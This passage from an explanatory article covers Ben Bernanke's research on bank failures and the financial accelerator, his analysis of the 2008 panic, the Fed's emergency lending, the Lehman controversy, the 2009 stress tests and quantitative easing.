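They also explained why some banking systems survived. Austria spent the 1920s merging failing banks into healthier ones, until the bank that had absorbed the most trouble, the Creditanstalt, collapsed in May 1931 and set off the worst phase of the European crisis. Sweden, Japan and the Netherlands also had banking problems in the 1920s, but they restructured their banks and closed the weakest, and all three got through the 1930s without a widespread panic. The organization of banking mattered too. Canada's banks had branches all over the country and none failed, while the United States had thousands of small banks that each depended on one town or crop.

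In a lecture published as *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression* (Bernanke, 1994), Bernanke said he regarded the evidence that the Depression had a monetary origin as compelling. He argued that monetary shocks spread around the world through the gold standard and did lasting damage, partly by causing financial crises and partly because wages failed to fall along with prices. This account is closer to Friedman and Schwartz's than the title of his 1983 paper might suggest.

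### The financial accelerator

Some of Bernanke's reasoning about the Depression also applies in ordinary times. A lender never knows as much about a project as the borrower does. In 1989 Bernanke and Mark Gertler published a model in which a lender has to pay to find out how a project turned out, which gives the borrower an opportunity to lie. The problem is smaller when borrowers have a lot of their own money at stake, because they bear more of the losses. Similarly, a home buyer who makes a large down payment gets better mortgage terms.

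In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, Bernanke (2018) defined the external finance premium as the difference between the full cost of borrowing and the return on a safe asset such as a Treasury bond. The premium tends to rise in recessions, when falling profits and asset prices reduce borrowers' net worth, which is what they own minus what they owe. Borrowers then invest less, which weakens the economy and reduces net worth again. This feedback, called the financial accelerator, makes a shock worse, whatever caused it.

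Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist (1998), in *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework*, built the idea into a model of the whole economy. It appeared in its final form in 1999. The key equation is:

E(Rₖ) = s(N / QK) × R

Here R is the return on a safe asset and E(Rₖ) is the return a firm expects on its capital, with a 3% return written as 1.03. N is the firm's net worth, and QK is the value of its capital, which is the price Q times the quantity K. The function s gives the premium, which rises as the firm's own funds cover a smaller share of its capital (N / QK). A firm invests until its expected return just covers the cost of borrowing, so a higher premium rules out projects that used to be worth doing.

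Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 80. Its net worth is 20, and its leverage (assets divided by net worth) is 5. The value of its assets then falls by 5%.

| | Before | After a 5% fall in asset values | After selling assets to restore leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Debts | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Net worth | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Leverage | 5 | 6.3 | 5 |

The firm still owes 80, so the whole loss comes out of its net worth, which falls by a quarter. Suppose that a 1% rise in leverage adds about 0.05 percentage points to the premium, an illustrative figure similar to ones economists often use. The rise in leverage from 5 to 6.3 would then increase the premium by about 1.2 points, say from 2% to 3.2%. If the firm had to refinance all its debt at the new rate, it would pay almost 1 more in interest each year, out of a net worth of only 15.

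The firm can respond in two obvious ways. It can put off buying equipment and hiring people, which reduces the income of its suppliers and workers. Or it can sell assets to repay debt, but after a loss of only 5, it would have to sell 20 of assets to return to its old leverage. If many firms in the same position sell at once, prices fall further and every firm's net worth falls again. After selling, this firm would need only a further 2% price drop for its net worth to fall from 15 to 13.5 and its leverage to rise back to about 5.4.

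The size of the effect depends mostly on how much debt a firm has. If a firm had the same assets of 100 but debts of only 20, its leverage would rise from 1.25 to about 1.27, and its premium would hardly change.

In their simulations, Bernanke and colleagues assumed much safer firms, which paid for half of their capital themselves. Even so, after a surprise interest rate cut of a quarter of a percentage point, output initially rose about 50% more with the accelerator than without it, and investment rose nearly twice as much. The accelerator amplifies good news as well as bad, because a boom that raises asset prices also makes borrowing cheaper.

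Those numbers come from a model whose settings the authors chose, so they show how large the effect could be under plausible assumptions. Later researchers who fitted such models to US data found a clearer role for the accelerator in investment than in total output. Its importance for output depends on the kind of shock that hits the economy. In *Risk Shocks*, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno (2014) added the accelerator to a standard model and let the riskiness of individual firms' projects vary over time. They estimated that changes in that risk were the most important cause of US business cycles. If they are right, credit markets pass on some of the most important shocks as well as amplifying shocks from elsewhere.

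The 1999 model cannot produce a panic, in which lending stops suddenly, because its mathematics describes small movements around a normal state of the economy. Bernanke himself later pointed out this important gap. Gertler and other economists have since built models that can produce panics.

### Was it the panic or the debt?

After 2008, economists had a new crisis to explain and far more data. House prices began falling in 2006, but the recession looked moderate until autumn 2008, when it became the worst since the 1930s. Bernanke compared two explanations. In the first, mortgage losses frightened investors who made short-term loans to banks and other financial firms. The investors refused to renew those loans, and credit became scarce even for borrowers with no connection to housing. In the second, developed mainly by the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, households had borrowed far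 too much during the housing boom and cut their spending when home values collapsed.

He collected 75 daily financial measures from 2006 to 2012, in four groups: housing and mortgages, short-term funding, other kinds of credit, and the solvency of banks. He then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to reduce them to four factors, each an index of measures that tended to move together. The factors matched the four groups fairly well, though the match was weakest for bank solvency. They also peaked in a sensible order: housing trouble came first, then stress in short-term funding, and then the flight from other credit, which was at its worst after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

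Bernanke then checked how well each factor predicted 11 monthly measures of the economy, including output, employment and consumer spending. He treated the funding and other-credit factors as signs of panic, and the housing and bank-solvency factors as signs of damaged balance sheets. The two panic factors together were statistically significant at the 1% level for nine of the 11 measures, all except housing starts and core inflation. The two balance-sheet factors together were significant at the 5% level for just one, capital goods orders. When he simulated monthly output using one factor at a time, the correlation with actual output was 0.88 for other credit and 0.80 for funding, but only 0.30 for housing.

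Bernanke argued that rates on credit card and corporate debt rose too fast and fell back too soon to be explained by borrowers becoming riskier, which would have been a balance-sheet problem. The finances of households and companies change slowly, and they changed differently from each other in this period. Yet the costs of household and corporate credit moved almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. A general flight by investors explains this better than the finances of both groups worsening at once.

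The dispute matters for policy. If the panic did most of the damage, governments were right to rescue banks first, even though the banks had helped cause the crisis. If household debt did, governments should have done more to reduce what people owed on their mortgages. Bernanke had helped run the rescues, and he wrote that his results supported the reasons officials had given for them. He therefore had a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make his analysis wrong.

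Mian and Sufi compared US counties and found that places where households had borrowed more before the bust suffered deeper downturns. A national panic struck all these counties at once, so it can't easily explain why some did so much worse than others. But comparing counties leaves out whatever harm they all shared, so the method is poor at measuring the panic's effect.

Bernanke's method has the opposite weakness, favoring sudden causes over slow ones. He looked for sudden breaks in financial markets and tested whether breaks in the economy soon followed. He acknowledged that household and bank balance sheets may change too gradually for his tests to detect their effects. He also accepted that the housing bust had helped set off the panic, so even a recession caused mostly by panic would have begun with mortgages.

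Other economists were less willing to treat the panic as the main cause of the Great Recession. *Financial panic and the Great Recession* (2018), a survey of the debate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes a dispute between Bernanke and Paul Krugman that became known as "the battle of the beards". Krugman gave more weight to the collapse of housing. According to Bruegel, Dean Baker thought the main cause was the burst housing bubble rather than the financial crisis.

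The timing supports Bernanke's explanation of the plunge in late 2008, since housing had already been declining for more than two years. But stress in the funding markets had eased by the end of 2008, while unemployment remained high for years, which supports his critics' explanation of the slow recovery. Bernanke himself similarly concluded that the panic explains the acute phase, while household debt worsened the early fall in spending and slowed the recovery. Two other studies he cited, one by his former coauthors Gertler and Gilchrist, found that both the panic and household debt played a significant role.

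### The 2022 Nobel Prize

Bernanke shared the prize with Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recognized him mainly for his work on the Depression. In the committee's view, he had shown that bank failures did much to turn a recession into a long depression, partly because they destroyed knowledge about borrowers that other lenders could not quickly replace. The prize was for research he had done long before he joined the Fed, not for his handling of the 2008 crisis.

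Diamond and Dybvig asked the more basic question of why anyone would build something as fragile as a bank. Their 1983 model is purely theoretical. Savers don't know when they will need their money, but worthwhile projects take years to pay off. A bank can fund those projects and still promise every saver cash on demand, because in normal times only a few people ask for it. But that promise exposes the bank to runs, which force it to abandon its projects at a loss. Deposit insurance removes savers' reason to run.

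Diamond and Dybvig explained how a sound bank can fail, and Bernanke gathered evidence on how such failures harm everyone else. His paper cited a 1981 draft of their work. In their model, society loses the projects that the bank ends early. In Bernanke's account, it also loses future projects, because nobody is left who knows which borrowers to trust.

Bernanke described a competing theory of bank runs by Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn, in which the threat of withdrawal keeps bankers honest and investors run to punish a bank they no longer trust. On that view, some runs are useful, and preventing all of them would protect bad banks.

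### What his theory leaves out

Earlier economists had blamed depressions on debt and finance. Irving Fisher described in 1933 how falling prices make debts harder to repay. Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argued in the 1970s that financial systems are inherently unstable. Bernanke cited all three, but he wanted an explanation that, unlike Minsky's and Kindleberger's, didn't require people to behave irrationally.

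Minsky's followers think this leaves out the most important part. In their account, years of calm lead borrowers and lenders to take more and more risk, which causes the crisis. Bernanke recorded a huge growth of debt in the 1920s, when urban mortgages rose from $11 billion to $27 billion, and recognized that it had made the later collapse worse. But he didn't try to explain why people had borrowed and lent so much. His research is much stronger on how a crisis spreads and why recovery is slow than on how to recognize a dangerous boom.

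Bernanke's research on the Depression also took a long time to become useful for forecasting. In 2018 he recalled that his academic work had inclined him as a policymaker to see the financial crisis as a serious risk to the wider economy, but that he had lacked usable estimates of how large the damage would be. The Fed's forecasts underestimated the rise in unemployment in 2009, even in scenarios meant to represent extreme financial stress. Twenty-five years after his paper on the Depression, central banks' standard models still had no good way to represent a breakdown in lending.

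## How did he handle the 2008 crisis?

Bernanke became chair of the Fed in February 2006, shortly before US house prices began to fall. He did not see the crisis coming, and the Fed was too lenient with the banks it supervised as the danger grew. Once the panic began, he had the Fed lend on a scale it had never attempted, largely in line with his research on the Depression. The most disputed part of his record is his handling of Lehman Brothers' failure. He says the Fed had no lawful way to prevent it, but there is good evidence against that claim.

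### Why he expected calm

In *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004), then a Fed governor, asked why the US economy had become so much steadier. Since the mid-1980s, the variability of quarterly growth had fallen by half and the variability of inflation by about two thirds. Economists attributed this to changes in the structure of the economy, better monetary policy or luck. Bernanke noted that if the cause was luck, the instability of the 1970s could return.

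He gave much of the credit to policy. He argued that central bankers in the 1970s had tried to keep unemployment lower than was possible, and had blamed unions and oil producers for inflation that their own policies were making worse. But when the economists James Stock and Mark Watson simulated the years after 1984 with the Fed's pre-1979 policies, they found that inflation would have been worse but output would have been about as steady. Bernanke replied that the effects of bad policy can look like bad luck. For example, easy money may have made the oil price rises of the 1970s possible.

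He also doubted that the world had become calmer, since financial crises had struck several regions in the 1990s. He apparently didn't worry that one might start in the United States, and he mentioned deeper and more sophisticated financial markets only as a possible source of stability. He ended by saying he was optimistic, because policymakers would not forget the lessons of the 1970s. They didn't forget, but the danger in 2008 came from a banking panic, the subject of his own research, rather than from high inflation.

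### Should a central bank burst bubbles?

Five years earlier, Bernanke and Gertler (1999) had argued in *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility* that a central bank should not raise interest rates merely because share or property prices look too high. It should react only when those prices signal a change in future inflation. They wrote that nobody can reliably tell a bubble from a justified rise, and that trying to prick a bubble can set off a panic. A central bank that focuses on inflation will tend to raise rates during a boom anyway, because people who feel richer spend more.

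They tested this by adding a stock market bubble to their financial accelerator model. The central bank in the model follows a rule:

interest rate = normal rate + β × expected inflation + ξ × stock prices' deviation from normal

They compared a weak response to inflation (β = 1.01) with a strong one (β = 2). They also compared a bank that ignores stocks (ξ = 0) with one that raises its rate by a percentage point when stocks are 10% above normal (ξ = 0.1). The table shows the resulting variance of output and inflation. Lower numbers mean a steadier economy.

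| Central bank's policy | Output | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak on inflation, ignores stocks | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Strong on inflation, ignores stocks | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Weak on inflation, reacts to stocks | 5.9 | 120.0 |
| Strong on inflation, reacts to stocks | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the simulations, reacting to stock prices did great harm if the central bank responded weakly to inflation, but barely affected output if it responded strongly. The results therefore support fighting inflation more than they support ignoring asset prices.

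In *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility* (2011), Kuttner examined the assumptions behind these results. Bubbles in the model arise by themselves, so a central bank cannot feed them with low interest rates or shrink them with high ones. A burst bubble does little lasting damage unless the modeler adds a second, negative bubble after it. Kuttner also pointed out that the real crisis came when inflation was low and stable, so a central bank watching only inflation would have had little reason to act.

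Bernanke and Gertler did warn that the accelerator is stronger when borrowers have more debt. They guessed that a 25% fall in US shares would do only temporary damage in 1999, when American balance sheets were strong, but that the same fall in Japan would be grave. American households lost $8.3 trillion of stock market wealth between 2000 and 2002, and the recession was short and mild, which supported the first guess. By 2007, banks and households were in a much weaker position, and the policy rule did not account for this.

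Higher interest rates might not have helped much. The rival paper *Asset Prices in a Flexible Inflation Targeting Framework* recommended that central banks react to badly misaligned prices without targeting them. But when Kuttner compared countries in the years before the crisis, he found almost no relationship between their interest rates and their stock and property prices. He concluded that small rate increases were unlikely to restrain a boom. Bernanke and Gertler had wanted regulation to limit the risks banks and companies took, so their advice depended on supervisors doing that job well.

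### House prices and subprime loans

In July 2005, when Bernanke was the White House's chief economist, a CNBC interviewer asked him for the worst case if house prices fell substantially across the country. He rejected the premise, calling it "a pretty unlikely possibility" and saying that prices had never fallen nationwide, according to a transcript in CEPR's *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits*. House prices had fallen in the Depression, the period he knew best, so his claim could only be true of the decades since the Second World War.

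That October, in *The Economic Outlook*, Bernanke (2005) told Congress that house prices had risen nearly 25% in two years. He acknowledged some local speculation but thought the national rise mostly reflected growth in jobs, incomes and the number of households, along with low mortgage rates and limits on building. Three weeks later CEPR, a Washington think tank, published a reply addressed to him, *Do Bubbles Bother Bernanke?* (2005), which pointed out that house prices had risen much faster than rents. This was a good objection, because more jobs and households should raise rents too. Of his main reasons, only low mortgage rates would be expected to raise prices without raising rents.

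His best-known mistake came in March 2007, when he told Congress in *The economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2007) that the effect of subprime trouble on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". Subprime loans are mortgages to people with poor credit records. The ones going bad had variable interest rates, and variable-rate subprime loans made up slightly less than 10% of all mortgages. Prime loans and fixed-rate loans were still performing well, and employment was growing. Bernanke also said that the housing downturn could be worse than expected and spread to jobs and spending. But the Fed's main worry was inflation, and it had kept its interest rate at 5.25% since the previous June. Senator Charles Schumer, who chaired the Joint Economic Committee, told him at a later hearing that the subprime mess had proved to be a contagion.

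Bernanke had been roughly right about the size of the problem. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012) put the potential losses on subprime loans in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and noted that the world's stock markets sometimes lose more in a day. But he had misjudged who would bear the losses and how they had borrowed. Losses on internet stocks had been spread among many kinds of investors, while mortgage losses were concentrated in banks, securities dealers and investment vehicles that had borrowed heavily. Many of these were "shadow banks", which borrowed short-term and held long-term assets as banks do, but without deposit insurance or routine access to loans from the Fed.

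In *Reflections on a Year of Crisis*, Bernanke (2009) explained the panic using repo, a kind of loan that shadow banks relied on heavily. A dealer hands over securities as collateral and borrows slightly less than they are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 5%, a dealer needs only $5 of its own money to hold $100 of securities. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the same $5 supports only $25 of securities, so the dealer must find more money or sell the other $75 worth. Those forced sales push prices down, as in the accelerator, which makes other dealers' lenders nervous too.

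Bernanke's two excuses for missing this are that panics are partly self-fulfilling, which makes them hard to predict, and that this one grew mostly outside ordinary banks. Investors missed the panic too. In early September 2008, with the Fed's rate at 2%, they saw little chance that it would be below 1.75% six months later. By December the rate was almost zero. The excuses are reasonable for the timing and severity of the panic. They don't cover the condition of the banks that the Fed was supposed to examine, or his view of house prices, since CEPR's economists had publicly explained what was wrong with it.

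### The Commission's verdict on supervision

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what caused the crisis. In January 2011, six of its ten members concluded that the crisis could have been avoided. They faulted the Fed in particular for not using its power to set sound standards for mortgage lending. Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed during most of the boom, so he bears much of the blame. But Bernanke was a governor from 2002 to 2005, and under his chairmanship the Fed did not adopt tougher mortgage rules until July 2008.

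The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had questioned Bernanke under oath the previous September, in a hearing transcribed as *Too Big to Fail* (2010). The commission's chair, Phil Angelides, described how the bank Wachovia had grown from about $250 billion in assets to $782 billion by 2007 and had bought a large portfolio of risky mortgages. Regulators did not downgrade it until July 2008. Angelides asked why they had missed so much.

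Bernanke answered that Congress had told supervisors to check the safety of individual firms and had given nobody the job of looking for risks to the whole system. He also said that regulators had come to rely on banks' own assessments of risk as the banks grew more complicated, and had worried about losing business to London and Tokyo. But he admitted that supervisors had underestimated the danger that firms would run short of cash, and how much risk was still concentrated in the largest ones.

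The gap in the law was real, and Congress filled part of it in 2010. But the Fed already had the authority to insist on sensible mortgages and to make banks measure their own risks. Bernanke conceded much of this in 2012, when he said that regulators could have demanded more and better capital, and that in some cases they had known banks' information systems were poor but had not pressed hard enough for fixes.

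Three of the Commission's Republican members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), spread the blame more widely in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, listing ten essential causes. They treated the Fed's policy as one contributor to a credit bubble, alongside money flowing in from abroad and investors who charged too little for risk. In *Implications of the Financial Crisis for Economics* (2010), Bernanke argued that the crisis was more a failure of economic engineering and management than of economic science. That defends economists better than it defends the Fed, because bank supervision is a form of management.

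### How the Fed lent

The Fed started cutting interest rates in September 2007 and had brought its rate down from 5.25% to 2% before Lehman failed. It did not cut again until 8 October 2008, more than three weeks after the failure, when it lowered the rate by half a point together with five other central banks. By mid-December the rate was between zero and 0.25%. Bernanke wrote in his memoir that the Fed should have cut the day after Lehman's bankruptcy.

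Lower rates support spending and asset prices, but they can't stop a run by themselves. A lender who fears losing everything won't keep lending just because the Fed has cut rates by half a point. To stop the run, the Fed had to act as lender of last resort.

The Fed already lent to banks through its "discount window", but banks avoided it because borrowing there could make them look desperate. So in December 2007 the Fed began to auction loans, which let many banks borrow at once without any standing out. It also arranged swap lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. European banks had borrowed dollars short-term to buy American assets, but their own central banks could not create dollars. Under a swap line, the Fed exchanged dollars for euros or francs, and the foreign central bank lent the dollars to its banks. The foreign central bank took the risk that those banks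 would fail, and it later returned the dollars with interest. By the end of October 2008, the Fed had swap lines with 14 central banks.

To lend to firms that weren't banks, the Fed needed a special power under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which, as it stood in 2008, let it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five governors normally had to agree, the borrower had to be unable to get enough credit from other banks, and the collateral had to satisfy the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. When the Fed opened a facility for securities dealers in March 2008, such firms borrowed from it directly for the first time since the Depression, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*.

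| Announced | Program | How it worked | Approximate peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2007 | Term Auction Facility | Banks bid for loans, at first for about a month | $490 billion |
| December 2007 | Swap lines | Foreign central banks borrowed dollars for their banks | $580 billion |
| 11 March 2008 | Term Securities Lending Facility | Dealers exchanged hard-to-sell securities for Treasury bonds | $235 billion |
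| 16 March 2008 | Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Dealers borrowed cash overnight | $150 billion |
| 19 September 2008 | Money market fund facility | Banks borrowed to buy assets from money market funds | $150 billion |
| 7 October 2008 | Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies obtained three-month loans | $350 billion |
| 25 November 2008 | Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Investors borrowed to buy securities backed by consumer and business loans | $50 billion |

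The Fed's lending programs for dealers addressed the repo problem. A dealer that could borrow from the Fed against its securities no longer had to sell 75 of them when private lenders raised the haircut, so those lenders had less reason to withdraw their money.

The autumn programs were a response to a different run, this time on money market funds. People regard savings in these funds as being as safe as a bank deposit. The funds lend much of the money to companies for a few weeks or months by buying their IOUs, called commercial paper. One large fund had bought Lehman's commercial paper. On 16 September it announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar each, and over the next few weeks investors withdrew more than $400 billion from similar funds. The Fed lent banks the money to buy the funds' assets, so the funds could pay investors without selling them at very low prices. It then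 lent to companies in the funds' place. The Treasury also temporarily insured the funds.

Loans under the Fed's emergency programs peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, according to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Policies and Processes for Managing Emergency Assistance* (2011), an audit for Congress. The Fed set its rates below market rates during the panic but above normal ones, so that borrowers would leave when markets recovered. Borrowers did leave, and the programs had closed by the end of June 2010.

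Loans give a sound firm time, but they don't cover its losses. On 3 October Congress authorized $700 billion to stabilize the financial system, a measure Bernanke had strongly supported. Later that month the Treasury began putting capital into banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed their new debt. The Fed therefore can't take all the credit for ending the panic. Output also shrank at an annual rate of nearly 6% over the next two quarters. Still, the worst of the panic was over within a few months, while the banking crises of the early 1930s had lasted more than two years.

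### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, nearly collapsed in March 2008 when its repo lenders withdrew their funding. JPMorgan Chase was willing to buy it but didn't want the full risk of its mortgage assets, so the Fed agreed to lend $30 billion against them. The run ended because JPMorgan, a much stronger bank, now guaranteed Bear's debts.

Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, ran out of money in September. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer. Bank of America chose to buy Merrill Lynch instead, and the British bank Barclays could not get approval from its regulators in time. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

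The next day the Fed gave the insurer American International Group (AIG) an $85 billion line of credit. AIG had sold insurance-like contracts on mortgage securities to many of the world's largest financial firms, and it now owed them more cash than it could raise. It also insured tens of millions of people. The Fed judged that AIG's assets, which included healthy insurance businesses, were worth enough to secure the loan. The government later expanded the rescue to as much as $182 billion.

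Bernanke says the Fed treated Lehman differently because it could not prevent the firm's failure. In his 2009 account, Lehman's available collateral "fell well short" of the loan it needed, the Fed could not legally lend without security, and nobody in government yet had the power to put capital into the firm or wind it down safely.

The economist Laurence Ball rejected this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), concluding that the Fed had the legal authority to rescue Lehman and that fears about its authority were not why it held back. He used interviews, documents and emails that the Commission and the bankruptcy court's examiner had gathered with subpoena powers. In *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (2018), he found that Fed officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but hardly mentioned until afterward whether its collateral was adequate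 or a loan was legal. Ball also examined Lehman's finances himself and concluded that it had ample collateral and could probably have survived on the terms the Fed gave other dealers.

Ball also gave a different account of who made the decision. Niepelt's *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?* quotes a passage in which Ball named Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson as the main decision maker, even though Paulson had no legal authority over the Fed's loans. Ball thought political opposition to bailouts had influenced Paulson, and that neither Paulson nor the Fed fully anticipated the damage. If Ball is right, the episode casts some doubt on the reputation for independence that Shah praised when Bernanke joined the Trust.

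Bernanke's defenders have some good replies. Hennessey and colleagues argued in 2011 that the same officials intervened wherever they could in 2008, and would surely have saved Lehman if they had seen a lawful and workable way. In his memoir, Bernanke wrote that he and Paulson were deliberately vague after the bankruptcy about whether they could have saved the firm, because admitting that they lacked the power might have frightened markets more. This may explain why officials didn't emphasize the legal argument until later, but not why they hardly discussed it in private before the bankruptcy.

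A stronger reply is that a loan might have failed. Unlike Bear Stearns, Lehman had no buyer to stand behind its debts. If its losses had already wiped out its capital, as Bernanke believed, the Fed's money would have let short-term lenders get their money out and left the Fed with the remaining assets. Ball's estimate of the collateral also depends on valuing assets that few people wanted to buy at the time.

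Ball has the stronger legal argument. Section 13(3) let the Reserve Bank judge the quality of the collateral, so the Fed was free to refuse Lehman but would have had trouble showing that it was legally required to. The AIG loan shows how much freedom the Fed had, since nobody could value a group of insurance companies precisely in a day or two. Bernanke said in 2009 that during such a panic the line between a firm that is short of cash and one that is insolvent "may be quite blurry". It is still uncertain whether a loan would have saved Lehman or only postponed its failure.

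### The 2009 stress tests

By early 2009 the large banks could borrow, but investors still didn't know which of them would survive a long recession. In late February the Fed and two other regulators began examining the 19 largest bank holding companies together. According to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), these firms held two thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists did the work.

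The examiners estimated each firm's losses and income over two years in a recession worse than most forecasters expected. In this scenario the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and barely grew in 2010, unemployment averaged 8.9% and then 10.3%, and house prices fell by 22% and then another 7%. They then asked whether each firm would still have enough capital to keep lending.

The regulators published the results on 7 May, firm by firm. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) projected losses of about $600 billion in the scenario, most of them on loans, especially mortgages and other consumer debt. Nine firms had enough capital, and the other ten needed a total of $75 billion more, including about $34 billion for Bank of America. Those ten had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, as Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer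 Update on Capital Assessment of 19 Bank Holding* (2009) reported.

Publishing the results mattered because investors had been treating every large bank as a possible failure. They now had a loss estimate for each bank and enough detail to check it against their own estimates. They also knew the Treasury would supply any capital a bank couldn't raise privately. The tested banks raised $120 billion from private investors in the following months.

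Critics said at the time that the adverse scenario was too mild, and unemployment did turn out higher than it assumed, averaging 9.3% in 2009. But house prices fell less than assumed, and the banks survived. It's hard to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the tests and how much from the Treasury's promise, because the promise was already in place when investors learned the results. The promise probably made it easier to publish the results honestly, since a regulator with no money behind it would risk starting a run by announcing that ten banks were short of capital.

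### Did the rescues encourage more risk?

The main objection to the rescues is moral hazard. If lenders expect the government to save a large firm, they charge it too little interest and don't watch what it does with their money, so the firm can borrow more and take bigger risks. The rescue of Bear may have led Lehman's lenders and managers to expect the same treatment and made them slower to protect themselves. In that case the Fed made matters worse twice, by raising the expectation in March and failing to meet it in September. The Commission's majority also thought the government's inconsistent treatment of failing firms had added to the panic.

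Bernanke and Gertler had warned in their 1999 paper that when governments free banks to take new risks but continue to guarantee their debts, speculation and collapse often follow. As chair, Bernanke argued that the middle of a panic was the wrong time to teach lenders a lesson, because people who had nothing to do with a failing firm's risks would suffer too. He also said the Fed had lent against good collateral. By 2012, the Bear and AIG loans had either been repaid with interest or were backed by assets worth comfortably more than the balance still owed.

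Repayment shows that the loans were sound, but the rescues could still have created moral hazard by encouraging other firms to take more risks later. Shareholders in Bear and AIG lost most of their money, so owners of other firms had little reason to want a similar rescue. Creditors of Bear and AIG did much better. AIG's trading partners, for example, received full value on contracts they might have struggled to collect on in a bankruptcy.

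Bernanke wanted to make future rescues unnecessary. In written testimony quoted in beSpacific's *Fed Chairman Testifies on Causes of the Recent Financial and Economic Crisis* (2010), he said that a promise never to bail anyone out would not be credible on its own, because few governments would accept the economic damage of keeping it. He preferred stricter rules for the largest firms and a legal procedure for closing one safely while making its creditors pay. In 2010, Congress created that procedure and barred the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue individual firms, as the Fed had done with Bear and AIG.

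He told the Commission that these pressures would lead some of the largest firms to shrink or break up. General Electric did sell most of its lending business, partly to escape the stricter rules, but JPMorgan Chase is far larger than it was in 2010. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the legal insurance limit, because they feared the run would spread.

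## How did he run the Federal Reserve after the panic, and what has he said about forecasting?

By the summer of 2009 the panic was over, but unemployment was still rising and the Fed had already cut its short-term interest rate almost to zero. For the rest of his time as chair, Bernanke tried to help the economy by buying bonds on a huge scale and telling the public how long rates would stay low. Most studies find that these policies sped up the recovery, though economists disagree about how much. In 2024, ten years after leaving the Fed, he reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England, which is his most direct work advising an institution that must make decisions under deep uncertainty.

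### What a central bank can do at zero

People can always hold cash, which pays no interest, so a central bank can't push rates far below zero. But mortgages and corporate borrowing depend mostly on longer-term rates, which were still well above zero in 2009. Bernanke (2020), in *The New Tools of Monetary Policy*, divided the yield on a long-term bond into two parts:

long-term yield = average short-term rate expected over the bond's life + term premium

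The term premium is the extra return investors want for lending their money for a long time. Suppose they expect short-term rates to be zero for two years and 3% for the following eight. The average over ten years is 2.4%, and with a term premium of 1% a ten-year bond yields 3.4%. If the central bank persuades them that rates will stay at zero for four years, the average falls to 1.8%. If it also halves the term premium, the yield falls to 2.3%, even though today's short-term rate hasn't changed.

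Forward guidance, meaning public statements about future interest rates, affects the first part, while quantitative easing (QE) mainly affects the second. In QE, the Fed buys long-term bonds and pays for them by creating reserves, which are deposits that banks hold at the Fed. That leaves fewer long-term bonds for investors, who bid up the price of those that remain and of substitutes such as corporate bonds. A higher price means a lower yield. QE also affects the first part, because investors are usually confident that a central bank won't raise rates while it is buying bonds.

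| Program | Announced | Ended | What the Fed bought | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QE1 | November 2008, expanded March 2009 | March 2010 | Mortgage securities, debt of the mortgage agencies, Treasury bonds | $1.7 trillion |
| QE2 | November 2010 | June 2011 | Treasury bonds | $600 billion |
| QE3 | September 2012 | October 2014 | Mortgage securities and Treasury bonds | $1.6 trillion |

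Between QE2 and QE3, the Fed also sold short-term Treasury securities and bought longer-term ones, which lowered long-term yields without enlarging its holdings. Net purchases under all the programs came to about $3.8 trillion, or 22% of a year's US output. The Fed's total assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in mid-2007 to about $4.5 trillion in late 2014.

The Fed's forward guidance started badly. In 2009 and 2010 it used vague language about keeping rates low, and forecasters went on expecting an early increase. In August 2011 it said that rates would stay near zero at least until mid-2013, and it later extended the date to mid-2015. In December 2012 it dropped the date and said it would not consider raising rates until unemployment had fallen to 6.5%, provided inflation stayed moderate. The yield on two-year Treasury bonds, a good guide to what investors expect the Fed to do, fell from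 near 1% in early 2010 to about 0.25% by late 2011.

A central bank may later want to break such promises. A promise of low rates helps most today if people believe the Fed will keep rates low even after the economy has recovered, when it will be tempted to raise them. Economists call guidance that forecasts policy "Delphic", after the oracle, and guidance that commits the central bank "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast. Critics said the Fed's early guidance was Delphic when it should have been Odyssean.

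### How much did it help?

On the five days when investors learned most about QE1, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell a total of one percentage point, and yields on mortgage securities fell 1.3 points. The announcements of QE2 lowered the ten-year yield by only about 0.2 points. Skeptics concluded that QE works only in a panic, when markets badly need a buyer. They also doubted that its effects last, since the ten-year yield was higher when the QE1 purchases ended than before the Fed announced them.

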